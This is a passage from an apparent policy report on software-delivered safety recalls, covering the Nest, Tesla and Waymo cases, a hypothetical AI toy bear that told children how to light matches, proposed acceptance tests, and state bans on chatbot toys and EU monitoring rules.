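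On 21 May the CPSC announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms, offering owners a refund or a repair (CPSC, 2014). The repair was the automatic update that disabled the gesture. HotHardware's *Uncomfortable Nest "Recalls" Smoke And CO Detectors Due To Alert Failure* explained that owners could confirm they had the update by looking for a greyed-out button in Nest's app. A remote update can therefore legally be a recall in the United States, because the Consumer Product Safety Act lists repair among the remedies and a repair doesn't have to be physical.

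According to CPSC, the update went only to Nest alarms that were connected wirelessly and linked to a Nest account. An alarm can detect smoke without wifi, so an offline Nest still worked but kept its dangerous fault until its owner acted.

Daikin had the same difficulty in June 2024, when it recalled heat pumps that could expose people to excessive heat. CPSC's *Daikin Comfort Technologies Manufacturing Recalls Daikin FIT* describes a remote update for connected units, while owners of offline units had to register for instructions. The Government of Canada's *Daikin, Amana and Goodman-branded heat pumps recalled* advised owners without the update to turn the unit off if they had no immediate need for air conditioning. The exception for owners who did need it is sensible, since a house without cooling can also be dangerous in a heatwave.

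In December 2022, Samsung recalled about 663,500 washing machines that could overheat. Machines with Wi-Fi downloaded a software fix, and owners of the others could ask for a free plug-in device that installed it.

A software update can't fix every defect. In September 2026 Daikin recalled about 4,633 through-the-wall air conditioners and heat pumps with a circuit that can emit flames if it shorts. The remedy is a refund, according to CPSC's *Daikin Comfort Technologies Manufacturing Recalls Amana Through-The-Wall Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* (2026).

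Household recalls that rely on software are hard to count. The CPSC labelled the Nest remedy "Refund, Repair", a label it could also use for replacing a loose screw. American car recalls are easier to count this way because the report form has a separate entry for the type of remedy, which a company can fill in as "Software".

Nest and Daikin both changed software on the device, so their recalls don't settle whether changing software on a server also counts as a repair. The Act lets the Commission order a company to repair the defect "in such product", and Bruno's maker could argue that a fault on a server isn't in the bear. But a maker that hopes to avoid refunds is unlikely to argue this, because its cheapest remedy would then not count as a repair.

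### Tesla's driver-assistance recalls

Cars have a much longer record of software recalls than toys or appliances. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees these recalls, and Tesla carried out three large ones in 2022 and 2023 for systems that help with steering, speed and braking.

| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, Full Self-Driving Beta | 53,822 | Cars could roll slowly through all-way stop junctions | Switched off the rolling stop |
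| February 2023, Full Self-Driving Beta | 362,758 | Cars could go straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop fully at a stop sign or respond too slowly to speed limits | Changed how the cars behaved in these situations |
| December 2023, Autopilot | 2,031,220 | Controls might not prevent drivers from misusing the system | Added and changed warnings, attention checks and penalties |

The first two rows both involve cars failing to stop fully at stop signs. The causes may have differed, but a regulator who closed the case in 2022 because the rolling-stop feature had been removed would have missed the later problem.

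The Autopilot recall is the closest of the three to Bruno's case, because the danger depended on how people responded to the product. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay alert. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla agreed to the recall but said it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

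Tesla's update had five parts:

1. An optional setting let drivers turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would switch off the whole system, and the car would slow noticeably.
2. Cars demanded more attention when they approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
3. Cars monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
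4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
5. Warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y became larger and moved higher up the screen.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the cars, and at the same time opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had already identified 20 crashes involving cars with the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. In six, it went out of control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

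Those 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed, because two million cars will have some crashes even with an excellent system, and the update might have prevented many more. To find out whether it did, NHTSA needed crash rates with and without the update. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), it asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, separating cars that had the update from those that didn't.

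The agency's own tests are more worrying. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began. Drivers who covered the camera might therefore have got little benefit from that part of the remedy.

The steering setting was also off by default in cars that received the update, and testers changed it while driving. Tesla could truthfully report that a car had the remedy even if the owner had never opened the settings menu. Bruno's maker would make the same mistake by releasing a safe mode that parents had to find and switch on in an app.

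Tesla had also altered the new attention checks after releasing them. NHTSA listed this under "Remedy Permanence" and asked why Tesla had made each change. It also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall, one to address crashes on wet roads and the other to address crashes in turn lanes.

Outside experts doubted that better monitoring could solve the underlying problem. Missy Cummings, a professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that many drivers stop concentrating once a car takes over the steering, and that monitoring can't force them to pay attention. The inquiry appears to still be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. The regulator has crash reports, a test track and the power to demand mileage records, but it has apparently not settled whether this one software remedy worked.

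Another Tesla recall had a clearer result. The power steering could fail in about 376,000 cars because of electrical stress on a circuit board, and Quartz (2026) reported that Tesla addressed this with a remote update. The company began sending the update in October 2023 and filed the recall in February 2025. According to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026), complaints fell noticeably, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 but will keep monitoring the remedy.

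Steering failures are easier to count than unsafe remarks by the bear, because a driver notices when the wheel becomes hard to turn, while a child's parents may be in another room when Bruno talks about matches. A fall in complaints would therefore be much weaker evidence that a repair to the bear had worked.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns and operates the cars that use its automated driving system. It knows where every car is and which software it is running, so it should be better able to repair a product remotely than almost any other company. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a tally of NHTSA data, lists six recalls covering 13,057 vehicles by August 2026. Waymo filed two more in November. The 13,057 figure counts the same cars repeatedly, as the fleet affected in November was only 4,488.

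| Recall filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the movement of a towed pickup truck | Update |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Update |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drove, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
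| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving, then an update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic | Update |

An update created the school bus problem. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. The new software could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on while children might still be crossing. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, and it had worked without this fault before the update.

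Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided to recall them in December, after it had finished the repair. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

But the cars kept passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

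Waymo's school bus incidents per mile could have fallen sharply after the software fix even if most of the incidents came later, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the repair was much longer. Waymo's cars were already driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so small differences in the rate matter. Waymo has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but a car can pass a school bus without getting a citation.

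Waymo's repair may have worked as described. It addressed cases in which the software determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the later incidents could have had other causes. Engineers need to know the cause, but a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever it is. A regulator should therefore test whether the dangerous behaviour has stopped, even if the company can show that it removed one cause.

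Waymo's freeway recalls are a clearer warning. In April and May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of them on one day. The company restricted freeway driving and developed an update meant to recognise the zones better and give them higher priority. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

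Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). None caused a collision or an injury. California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing their repeated entry into active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the November recall.

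Switching off freeway driving is a cruder remedy than the June update, but it is far easier to check, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into roadworks there. Bruno's maker could likewise keep conversation switched off until it has good evidence that the repair works.

### How many devices does an update reach?

Waymo can update its whole fleet because it owns every car. A company that has to rely on its customers fixes a much smaller share of its products. At a 2017 workshop on recalls, CPSC staff estimated that companies had corrected only about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands. That probably understates how many dangerous products people stopped using, since someone may throw away a faulty $10 toy without telling anybody. Owners are much more willing to act if the product is expensive and the company can contact them. Samsung reported in December 2016 that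 it had recovered more than 93% of the recalled Note 7 phones in the United States.

Suppose 100,000 connected heaters have a dangerous fault. If every owner has to arrange a repair and 6% do so, the company fixes 6,000 heaters. Now suppose that it can send an update, that 90% of the heaters are online, and that 2% of the installations fail:

- 90,000 × 0.98 = 88,200 heaters receive the update automatically.
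- The owners of the other 11,800 have to act, and if 6% of them do, that adds about 700.
- The company fixes about 88,900 heaters and leaves about 11,100 unrepaired.

An update that reaches nearly every heater can protect more people than a return program that few owners use, even if the update only partly fixes the fault. If returning a heater removes its danger completely, 6,000 returns out of 100,000 heaters remove 6% of the danger. An update that reached 88,900 heaters would do as much good by preventing only about 7% of the accidents they would otherwise cause. The share of heaters online is invented, and a company should publish its real figure, but the update's advantage is so large that the exact share hardly matters.

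An AI toy that depends on a server, such as Bruno, can't talk when it is offline, whereas a heater can still catch fire. A change on the maker's server therefore reaches every bear that relies on it before that bear can give another dangerous answer. The exceptions are toys that use a private server or a model in the family's home.

A high completion rate shows only that the devices have the new software. Waymo reached 100% in both the school bus and construction zone recalls, but the incidents continued. For Bruno, getting the update to the bears is easier than making sure it fixes the problem.

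### Is "recall" the wrong word?

HotHardware and Electrek put "recall" in quotation marks when they wrote about software remedies, and Elon Musk has called the word anachronistic for an over-the-air update. TechRadar's *Nest Protect smoke alarm not formally recalled as software update goes out* mistakenly told readers that there would be no formal recall, when the CPSC had just announced one.

Calling a software fix a "recall" can also do harm. The Nest announcement included the general warning that "Consumers should stop using this product unless otherwise instructed". An owner who read only that sentence and took down the alarm would have been less safe, because the alarm still worked with the gesture feature switched off. If people receive dozens of recall notices that require nothing from them, they may also ignore one that requires action, such as a notice about magnets.

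But the legal label obliges a company to put useful information on record. After a school district complained about Waymo's cars, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo later filed a report identifying the faulty software release, the cause, the number of cars and the dates of the repair. The agency could then compare later incidents with what Waymo had promised. If Waymo had changed the software quietly, outsiders would have struggled to establish even when it made the repair.

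Calling an update a recall doesn't guarantee that everyone affected gets a notice. Waymo owned all the cars in its school bus recall, so it had no customers to notify, and parents of children on those buses had to rely on the news. NHTSA also doesn't seem to require a recall for every safety update. In April 2026 the agency ended an inquiry into a Tesla remote-driving feature after Tesla improved the feature through a series of updates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

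It seems best to keep the legal category and improve the notices. A company should treat an update as a recall if it removes a danger the company had to report. That would include an update that stops Bruno from telling children how to light a match, but not one that corrects its pronunciation. The notice could begin, "You don't need to return Bruno. Between 1 February and 20 March, it may have told your child how to light a match." Parents would then know that they can keep the bear and should talk to their child.

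### An acceptance test for Bruno

Before Bruno starts talking again, someone independent of the maker should test the repaired version. The tester needs access to the server, the change records and a copy of the faulty version. The pass mark should be public before the test begins.

1. Freeze the version. The maker records the exact model, instructions, filters, memory settings and speech software, and changes none of them during the test. If the supplier offers only a general model name that it can redirect at any time, the maker can't honestly promise this and should choose another model.
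2. Reproduce the fault. The tester asks the faulty version the questions that produced lessons about matches. If it now answers safely, the test doesn't resemble the original conversations closely enough, and a clean result from the repaired version would mean little.
3. Repeat the failing questions on the repaired version, in a fresh conversation each time. If the old version failed three times in ten, 300 clean repeats would be strong evidence of improvement and would put the failure rate for those questions below about 1%.
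4. Vary them. The tester should use a small child's grammar, mistakes by the speech recognition software, and questions about lighters, candles and stoves. The maker shouldn't see all of these beforehand.
5. Hold long conversations. Some should approach the subject gradually, through birthday cakes or camping, and others should have nothing to do with fire.
6. Look for new failures. The tester compares both versions on ordinary questions and on other dangers, such as knives and medicines. A bear that refuses to discuss birthdays because cakes have candles is annoying. One that refuses to tell a child with a burn to fetch an adult is dangerous.
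7. Run about 3,000 varied conversations that resemble real use. By the rule of three, a clean run supports a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Software can hold most of these conversations, but people should still run a smaller set aloud with real bears. Another AI model can screen the transcripts, but people need to measure how many unsafe answers it misses. If it misses one in five, 3,000 conversations with nothing flagged support an upper limit no lower than 0.125% on the share of unsafe conversations.

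The 3,000-conversation test is demanding. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − p)^3,000:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A bear with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than the limit but would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. The tester could allow for this by planning a larger test that permits one or two failures. With one failure in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires roughly 4,750 conversations. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/n, which requires about 6,300. The tester has to choose the number of conversations and the permitted number of failures before starting, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep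 adding conversations until the result looks good.

The maker must also disclose every run of the test. A version that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing the basic test, so a maker that ran the test fourteen times would have about an even chance of passing at least once. It could then publish only the pass and leave out the failures.

If 30,000 Brunos each held two conversations a day, even a failure limit of 0.1% would allow 60 failures daily, which is far too many if Bruno explains how to light matches in each one. The regulator could require a larger test for the most dangerous answers, or the maker could stop Bruno from discussing fire at all.

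If an update passes the test, the maker should be allowed to restore conversation, but only with that version. Good test results can't guarantee good behaviour in use. Waymo validated its school bus update before releasing it, and problems continued. The maker could therefore restore conversation in a few hundred bears at first, with the agreement of the children's parents, and stop if a problem appears.

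Any new model or filter should go through the whole test procedure. A small correction to the instructions could have a shorter test that checks for the known failures and repeats a sample of ordinary conversations, if the regulator has agreed in advance what counts as small. If the supplier retires the tested model, Bruno should go back to songs and recorded stories until the replacement model passes.

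## Sales bans where recall powers do not reach

From early 2027, California and New York will ban the sale of any toy that contains a companion chatbot, however well the toy behaves. An inspector can usually check whether a toy contains one in minutes, while an acceptance test for Bruno takes thousands of conversations.

A ban on selling toys with chatbots avoids most of the problems with recalling them. The state doesn't have to reproduce the lesson about matches or establish which model gave it. Bruno's maker can't end the case by switching models on the morning of a hearing, because the toy would still contain a chatbot. No one has to settle whether emotional harm, which Feldman says is outside the CPSC's authority, counts as an injury.

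But, like a stop sale, a ban gives the 30,000 families who already own a Bruno no notice, refund or repair. It might leave them slightly worse off, since a company that can't sell new bears has less money and less reason to support the old ones.

### The two laws

California's SB 867 passed its final votes 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 10 September 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S.9408-A on 24 November. The table uses the enacted texts, from GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The California remedies come from a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026).

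| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Toys covered** | Physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16 | Toys for children of 12 or under, as federal law defines them |
| **What makes it a chatbot toy** | It includes a companion chatbot | It has an AI companion embedded in it or integrated with it |
| **Banned acts** | Making, selling, exchanging, possessing with intent to sell, offering to retailers | Making, selling, exchanging, distributing, holding for sale |
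| **Start** | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| **End** | 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2032 |
| **Who can sue** | Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation | The state attorney general |
| **Penalty** | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| **Required study** | None | None |

Giella's dates are correct, although neither text includes a calendar start date. California's ordinary statutes take effect on 1 January, and New York's ban begins on the 90th day after it became law.

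Both definitions depend on companionship. California's covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor say things likely to stir a user's emotions. New York takes the term "AI companion" from an earlier state law, which also concerns systems that simulate a lasting relationship.

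A maker could try to avoid the ban by giving the toy almost no memory, as with Miko 3 in 2025. The state could answer that a bear which greets a child as its best friend every morning sustains a relationship even if it forgets their conversations. A court might agree. If it didn't, a version of Bruno with little memory could stay on sale and keep explaining matches, because the definition concerns attachment, and a toy can teach a child about fire without it.

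### Who would enforce them?

A California parent who bought a Bruno in January 2027 could sue for $1,000, about ten times what a recall would refund, but would first have to show an injury. Paying $99 for an illegal toy might be enough, although the seller could argue that the family got the bear it wanted. If customers are happy, there may be no parent to bring the case, but public prosecutors could probably still use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

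Under the text, New York's attorney general can bring a case even if no child has been injured and no customer is unhappy. The court needs no proof of injury and can grant preliminary relief while the case continues. One violation that lasted 30 days could cost a company up to $450,000.

The weak point in New York's ban is its enforcement clause, which mentions only "operators", meaning those who operate or provide an AI companion in a toy. The ban itself covers everyone, and Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reports that it applies to online and physical shops. Bruno's maker is clearly an operator, but a shop could argue that it only sells the toy and doesn't provide the companion inside. The New York State Senate's first draft of the bill, in March, would have let the attorney general sue any person or business that broke the ban, so the amendment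 may have created this problem.

### Which toys would still get through

| Situation | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno is already in a family's home | The family can keep it | The family can keep it |
| A shop still has stock on the start date | Covered | Covered |
| An online seller ships from elsewhere | Probably covered when the buyer is in California | Covered if the sale is "in this state" |
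| The label says it is for adults | Covered if the seller markets it for children under 16 | Covered if it is really intended for children of 12 or under |
| A toy gains a chatbot by update after sale | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered |

*New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026) confirms that New York families can keep toys they own. But both bans apply to sales by any "person", so a mother in Fresno who puts her son's old Bruno on eBay would break California's law as written. California's ban also covers exchanges, so if Bruno's maker recalled the bear and offered replacements, handing one over in the state might be illegal unless the new bear had no chatbot.

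Unlike the new EU toy regulation, neither law lets shops sell off their old stock. A retailer with 40 Brunos on its shelves on 1 January has to return them or find a lawful use for them. Keeping them in a Californian warehouse for customers in Nevada looks risky, since the ban on possessing toys with intent to sell isn't limited to sales within the state. Retailers can also be liable even if they didn't know that a toy broke the law. The California Retailers Association asked legislators to make knowledge a condition of liability, but the enacted text doesn't.

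Online sales are harder to police. A seller in Shenzhen that ships a bear to Brooklyn is, on any sensible reading of the ban, selling it in New York, but collecting a penalty of $15,000 a day from that seller would be difficult. Enforcing the ban against marketplaces such as Amazon is easier, particularly if they store the toys.

Labeling a toy for adults shouldn't exempt it from either law. Earlier versions of SB 867 defined a toy by what the manufacturer designed or intended. The final version added "marketed", so a listing with "for kids 3+" in its title could bring the toy under the ban whatever age the seller enters elsewhere. New York relies on a federal definition that refers to the manufacturer's intention, but federal law counts the manufacturer's label only if it is reasonable, and also considers the advertising and what consumers commonly think the product is for. A companion device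 that a company actually sells to adults remains legal in both states, even if a parent gives it to a child.

The biggest gap in the bans is updates made after sale. Suppose Bruno goes on sale in Los Angeles with only recorded songs, and the maker switches on conversation a month later. The toy had no chatbot when the shop sold it, and nobody sells it again after the update. A state could argue that the update amounts to manufacturing a chatbot toy, or that the maker planned to add the chatbot from the start. If the maker charges for the new feature, that might count as a sale. These arguments are reasonable, but the wording of the bans does not clearly support any of them. Recall law also has difficulty with changes after sale, but the bans may have more, because the CPSC's rules at least cover a defect that arises from "some other cause".

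A second New York law, which Hochul signed in October 2026, may close much of this gap. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it prohibits a dozen kinds of unsafe feature when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18. Hughes explains that these include features that encourage self-harm, emotional dependence or sexually explicit conversation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot. Because it covers conversations rather than sales, it could apply to a Bruno that a family bought in 2025, or to one that started talking last week. It wouldn't necessarily cover conversations about matches, and shutting down the bear wouldn't refund the family, but the law is still closer to a recall than the toy ban is.

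### Two federal bills

Congress has considered a study and a ban. S. 5171, which a Senate committee advanced in August 2026, would have the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine start the study within six months of enactment. The study would cover the risk of physical, mental, emotional and social injury, and whether parents use the controls on these toys. The FTC and the CPSC would have to send Congress a joint action plan within two years of enactment.

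The bill sets no deadline for finishing the study, so the two agencies might have to write their plan without it. It is also awkward to ask the CPSC to help plan for emotional injury while its acting chairman maintains that the agency can't evaluate it. But if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the plan would be due in early 2029, well before either state's ban expires, so state legislators could draw on it.

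Representative Blake Moore's H.R. 8382, *To prohibit the manufacture and conveyance of certain products for children* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), goes much further. It would ban toys with chatbots nationwide from 180 days after enactment, with no expiry date. It defines a chatbot as any technology that uses AI or machine learning to hold interactive conversations, so Bruno's maker couldn't avoid the ban by deleting the bear's memory. But the definition might also cover a doll that uses machine learning only to recognise speech and then plays scripted lines. The ban also covers child care articles, which in federal law include products that help very young children sleep or feed, so a talking sleep aid for toddlers would be banned too.

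H.R. 8382 would not by itself let the CPSC order a recall. The bill treats a violation of its terms as a violation of section 19 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which lists what companies may not do. The CPSC could seek penalties and injunctions, and the import ban would allow officials to stop shipments at the port, which neither state can do. But the power to order refunds is in section 15 and depends on a substantial product hazard. The bill doesn't declare that a chatbot toy is one, so the CPSC would still have to find a substantial risk of injury.

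In practice, the bill could make recalls easier to negotiate. A company that had sold thousands of illegal toys would want to settle, and refunds would obviously be part of any settlement. That wouldn't help with toys sold before the ban started, since those sales broke no rule. Congress could provide for recalls more directly by adding a sentence that treats any banned toy as a substantial product hazard, and could cover the earlier sales by applying that sentence to toys already sold.

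### Maryland's alternative

A Maryland General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), would have regulated AI toys without banning them. It would have required a safety assessment before a toy went on sale, every year while it stayed on sale, and after any significant change to its AI features. The maker would have had to describe the foreseeable risks, explain how it was reducing them, and publish a summary that included its test results. A state review panel would have monitored compliance.

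A violation could have cost up to $50,000 and led to a mandatory recall. This fits Bruno's case better than anything in the two enacted bans. The February switch to another model supplier is surely a significant change, so a maker that skipped the new assessment would have broken the law even if nobody could prove what the bear said to a particular child.

Still, the bill had serious flaws. It left makers to assess their own toys and set no pass mark. It did not define a significant change or specify whether owners would get a refund. It also prohibited toys from producing any inappropriate content, so a toy that did so once in 100,000 conversations would have been as liable to recall as one that did so every evening. The bill died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*, but the idea of a new assessment after each significant change deserves another attempt.

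### Is a pause justified?

Supporters of the bans mostly argue that safety rules need time to catch up. Steve Padilla, the California senator who wrote SB 867, calls it a "pause button". In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, published by Padilla's office, Ted Lempert of the advocacy group Children Now says the bill gives the state time to get standards right before the toys reach children. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California adds that these toys are designed to simulate attachment, and that young children may not understand they are talking to a machine.

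Some of the evidence behind the California bill is about products other than toys. Padilla cited the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and the paediatricians cited a survey of adolescents who use AI companions. These are good reasons to worry about companion chatbots, but the boy used a phone app, which SB 867 doesn't cover, and it is hard to know what a teenager's experience implies for a four-year-old with an AI toy. PIRG's tests are more relevant because they were done on toys.

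The argument that the bans provide time also depends on somebody using that time. New York's original bill would have required four state officials to report within four years on more than a dozen subjects, including emotional dependence and how toys respond to a child in danger. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) shows that later versions omit the study. California doesn't require one either. When the bans expire, toy companies could start selling again under the rules that legislators now consider inadequate.

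The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the ban only postpones the problem, and that makers have no reason to compete on safety when "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell". The point about incentives seems right, and it applies to Amazon's delisting too. But the foundation prefers safety standards, which need a test that doesn't exist yet. Until it does, allowing the safer toys would mean trusting each company's judgment of which toys are safer.

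The foundation also warned that the bill would cover tutoring tools and learning platforms, because it then applied to any product for play by children under 18. The Civil Justice Association of California, a group that campaigns against excessive litigation, similarly objected to the definition of a toy. Legislators partly addressed these objections by lowering the age to 16 and limiting the ban to physical products. A robot that teaches spelling and chats with a child about their day would probably still be illegal.

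President Trump has objected to state AI laws in general, arguing that companies can't cope with 50 sets of rules. State rules on AI toys will differ. From February, a chatbot toy for 14-year-olds will be legal in New York and illegal in California, and Giella mentions a Pennsylvania bill for a three-year moratorium. But the burden is easy to exaggerate, because a company can comply with every ban by not shipping chatbot toys to those states, which is simpler than building a different version of Bruno for each state.

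### Could Washington override the state bans?

Trump's executive order of December 2025 asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child safety protections in place. A ban on chatbot toys ought to count as one of those protections. The order also set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, without explicitly exempting laws that protect children.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft concerns state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A ban on selling a toy bear doesn't seem to regulate AI development, so the state toy bans would probably survive.

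The White House offered Congress a different bargain that month, which would block state AI laws in exchange for federal measures including age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The deal might protect children on social media but remove the laws that protect them from talking toys, unless the negotiators kept an exception for those laws. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

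The Consumer Product Safety Act, an older federal law, could matter more. It generally bars a state from keeping its own safety requirement for a risk that a federal product standard already covers, unless the two are identical. The toy standard F963 has no provisions on speech, so the Act doesn't block the bans for now. If the industry's committee added a clause on dangerous instructions, a toy company could argue that the federal rule had displaced the state ones. California and New York would answer that their bans address emotional attachment, which such a clause wouldn't cover.

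## Monitoring products after sale

None of these bans stops a manufacturer from changing the AI model in a toy bear it has already sold. PIRG publishes its main tests in November, so if no parent complained about Bruno's February model change, the bear could explain how to use matches for nine months before a tester noticed.

**Post-market monitoring**, which means systematically collecting and reviewing data on how a product behaves after sale, is meant to close that gap. The maker is best placed to do it because every conversation passes through its server.

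### What to watch

The cheapest check is for the maker's software to ask the bear a fixed list of questions every hour through a test account. If Bruno refuses to explain matches at two o'clock but explains them at three, something has changed, even if the model supplier announced nothing. As in any test of the bear, the software should repeat each question and ask some of them late in a long conversation. This check will miss any danger that nobody thought to include in the list.

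To find other unsafe replies, the maker has to look at real use. Software can read each reply and flag the ones that seem unsafe. The useful figure is the share of conversations flagged for each version of the toy. Suppose 30,000 toy bears each have two conversations a day, and the software flags one conversation in 1,000, or 60 a day. If 1,000 of those bears run a different model and their rate triples, the total rises only to 64, which is easy to miss. Counting those bears separately shows a rise from two flags a day to six.

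Under Ferrario's proposed test of identity, toy bears that run on the two models may count as different systems, so a month without incidents in one group is no evidence about the other.

Monitoring should also cover complaints, including reviews and returns that only the shop sees. A parent who returns a talking teddy bear because "it said something weird" may be describing the first case of a serious fault. Whoever reads these messages needs the power to stop an update, or at least a direct way to reach someone who can.

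### The EU's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring all this. Providers of high-risk AI systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. They must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation. Authorities can demand that documentation, but Article 72 doesn't require providers to publish the plan or send anyone regular results.

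The AI Act also doesn't specify how many conversations to examine or what rate of unsafe answers should cause concern. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that legislators deleted this requirement in July. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which a recital on EUR-Lex describes as voluntary.

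The recital's justification is that providers need flexibility to design monitoring that suits them. Toys and lifts do need different monitoring, but flexibility also helps companies that would prefer to monitor very little. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) treated the draft monitoring duty as a form of auditing and urged legislators to turn its vague concepts into verifiable criteria, which Article 72 still lacks five years later.

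### Serious incident reports

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. A **serious incident** is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other harms, such as serious damage to property. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

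The word "indirectly" covers a case where a child gets badly burned after Bruno teaches them about matches, so the maker would struggle to argue that the matches caused the burn and the bear didn't.

However, if forty parents complain that Bruno explains matches and no child has been hurt, Article 73 probably requires no report. The American duty to report hazards starts earlier, when a company learns of a defect that could injure someone. The American trigger is better for catching a bad update quickly, at least if the CPSC accepts that a product's speech can be a defect.

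After reporting, the provider has to investigate and take corrective action. Before it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hinder a later inquiry into the causes. This would help preserve evidence that an overnight update would erase. But the wording covers investigations, so Bruno's maker could try to avoid the rule by calling its update a repair. Either way, the maker should save a copy of the faulty version before updating it.

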